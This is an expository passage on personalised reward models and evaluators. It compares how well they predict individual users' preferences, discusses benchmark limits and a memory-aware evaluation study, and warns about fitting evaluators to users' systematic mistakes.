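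Many newer systems learn from the person's own choices. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), a reward model infers someone's preferences from one set of their past comparisons, then predicts their choices in another set. The paper argues that a reward model shared by all users blends their differing preferences into one generic set.

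*FaST* (2025) needs less data because it learns very little about each person. Existing models score every response on a fixed list of features, and the person's answers to a questionnaire determine only how much each feature counts:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Suppose the features are brevity and warmth. A curt response scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, and a chatty one scores 0.3 and 0.9. Someone with weights of 2 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth would give the curt response 1.9 and the chatty one 1.05. With the weights reversed, the scores would be 0.85 and 1.95. A short questionnaire may be enough to estimate a few weights like these. But the weights can't express a preference for something the features don't measure, so the hashtag problem remains.

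The data for testing such systems rarely resemble what an ordinary user would provide. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which adapts a reward model to new users from a few examples, uses two datasets. One has 1,287 people with an average of six conversations each, which resembles what a product might collect from its users. The other has 40 people who each labelled about 3,750 pairs of summaries, an amount of work closer to a job.

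Other tests use artificial users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates personalised reward models on three widely used benchmarks. Two construct users who care about different qualities of a response, and the third simulates users by combining existing reward models in different proportions. A fixed combination of reward models picks the same response every time, so it has no self-consistency limit. Accuracy on such simulated users may therefore overstate how well a method would predict real people.

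To measure what personal information adds, researchers need to compare the same evaluator with and without it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) does this by training reward models with and without a summary of the user. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* makes a similar comparison using real people's judgments of answers to their own questions.

### The gain from personal memories

In that study, participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The chatbot had written one with access to facts about them and the other without. Most of the analysis covers the 291 pairs where a participant strongly preferred one response. The evaluator scored each pair on about a dozen features related to the use of memories, length, format and quality. It had information about the participant but was not fitted to their grades, because it learned the feature weights from other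 participants' choices.

| Evaluator | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always choose the response written without memories | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.2, given the person's memories | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2, given the memories and a rubric | 59.6% |
| Learned weights, memory features only | 62.5% |
| Learned weights, other features only | 67.0% |
| Learned weights, all features | 72.8% |

The full evaluator beat the prompted GPT-5.2 by 14.7 percentage points, but most of that gain came from learning what people generally like. Headings and length had the largest weights. Adding the memory features to the other features raised accuracy by 5.8 points, or about 17 of the 291 pairs.

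Participants tended to prefer Claude's responses with memories and Gemini's without, and were almost evenly split on GPT-5.2's. The results for each chatbot imply that always choosing the more popular type for that chatbot would have been right about 64% of the time, which is a stronger simple baseline than the 55.0% in the table. This rule has an advantage because it is based on the same results it is scored against, but it uses no information about the person or the content of the responses.

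By the slip formula, an evaluator could match up to about 85% of a person's choices. The paper describes 72.8% as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their strong preferences, but an evaluator can exceed that rate for the same reason that it can exceed the agreement between two people. If the formula holds, an evaluator that matches 72.8% of a person's choices predicts their settled preference about 83% of the time.

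Giving an evaluator more information about the person can also make it less accurate. Participants preferred the response with memories in 45.0% of these pairs. GPT-5.2 chose it in 67.2% when the researchers combined its verdicts from both presentation orders, and Skywork, a pretrained reward model, chose it in 81.1%. Without the memories, Skywork's accuracy rose from 52.9% to 58.8%. Both evaluators seem to have favored responses that mentioned personal facts, whether or not the person wanted them mentioned.

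The full evaluator was considerably more accurate when it could abstain on pairs it was unsure about. It was right on 83.7% of the half where it was most confident, and on 88.8% of the most confident quarter. These results imply an accuracy of about 62% on the less confident half, so the person would still have to grade those pairs. The version without memory features reached 82.2% on its own most confident half, which suggests that deciding when to abstain doesn't require much personal information.

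These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers selected pairs in which memories made a substantial difference, and they left out ties and slight preferences, which people repeated less reliably. Everyday use would involve many more close comparisons. The study also didn't test whether fitting the weights to each person would help, which would have been hard to tell from about nine usable judgments per participant.

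### Copying the person's mistakes

A perfect personal fit may not be desirable, because the evaluator would also copy the person's mistakes. If a user always passes medical answers that contain a certain false claim, an evaluator fitted to their grades will learn to pass them too. Some of EvalGen's users worried about this. Five of the nine said they couldn't judge some criteria as well as an automated check could. Word count is an example, since a program can count the words that a person would only estimate.

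The objection doesn't apply to random slips, because an evaluator can't predict them. If the evaluator learns only a few weights or rules, the slips mostly cancel out, and it may apply the person's standard more consistently than the person does. Systematic mistakes, however, look like preferences in the data. An evaluator can't tell from the grades alone whether a person believes a false claim or doesn't mind it.

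An evaluator should fit the person's standard rather than their grades. People can decide how much detail they want, but liking an answer doesn't make its claims true. A developer can therefore use personal grades for matters of taste and check facts, word counts and calculations separately. When the evaluator and the person disagree about something checkable, the tool can show the evidence and let the person revise the grade. If they change it, the original grade was a mistake by their own standard.

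This reply works less well when a mistake and a preference are hard to separate. A user who dislikes warnings in medical answers may reasonably prefer brevity or may underestimate the danger. Asking them to reconsider can also change what they want. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 15 practitioners refining automated evaluators sometimes changed their own judgments as well as the criteria. Some of those changes may have been corrections and others deference to the evaluator's explanations. In either case, agreement rises without the evaluator getting better at predicting what the person would have said alone. To measure how well it predicts that, the developer needs new grades that the person gives before seeing the evaluator's.
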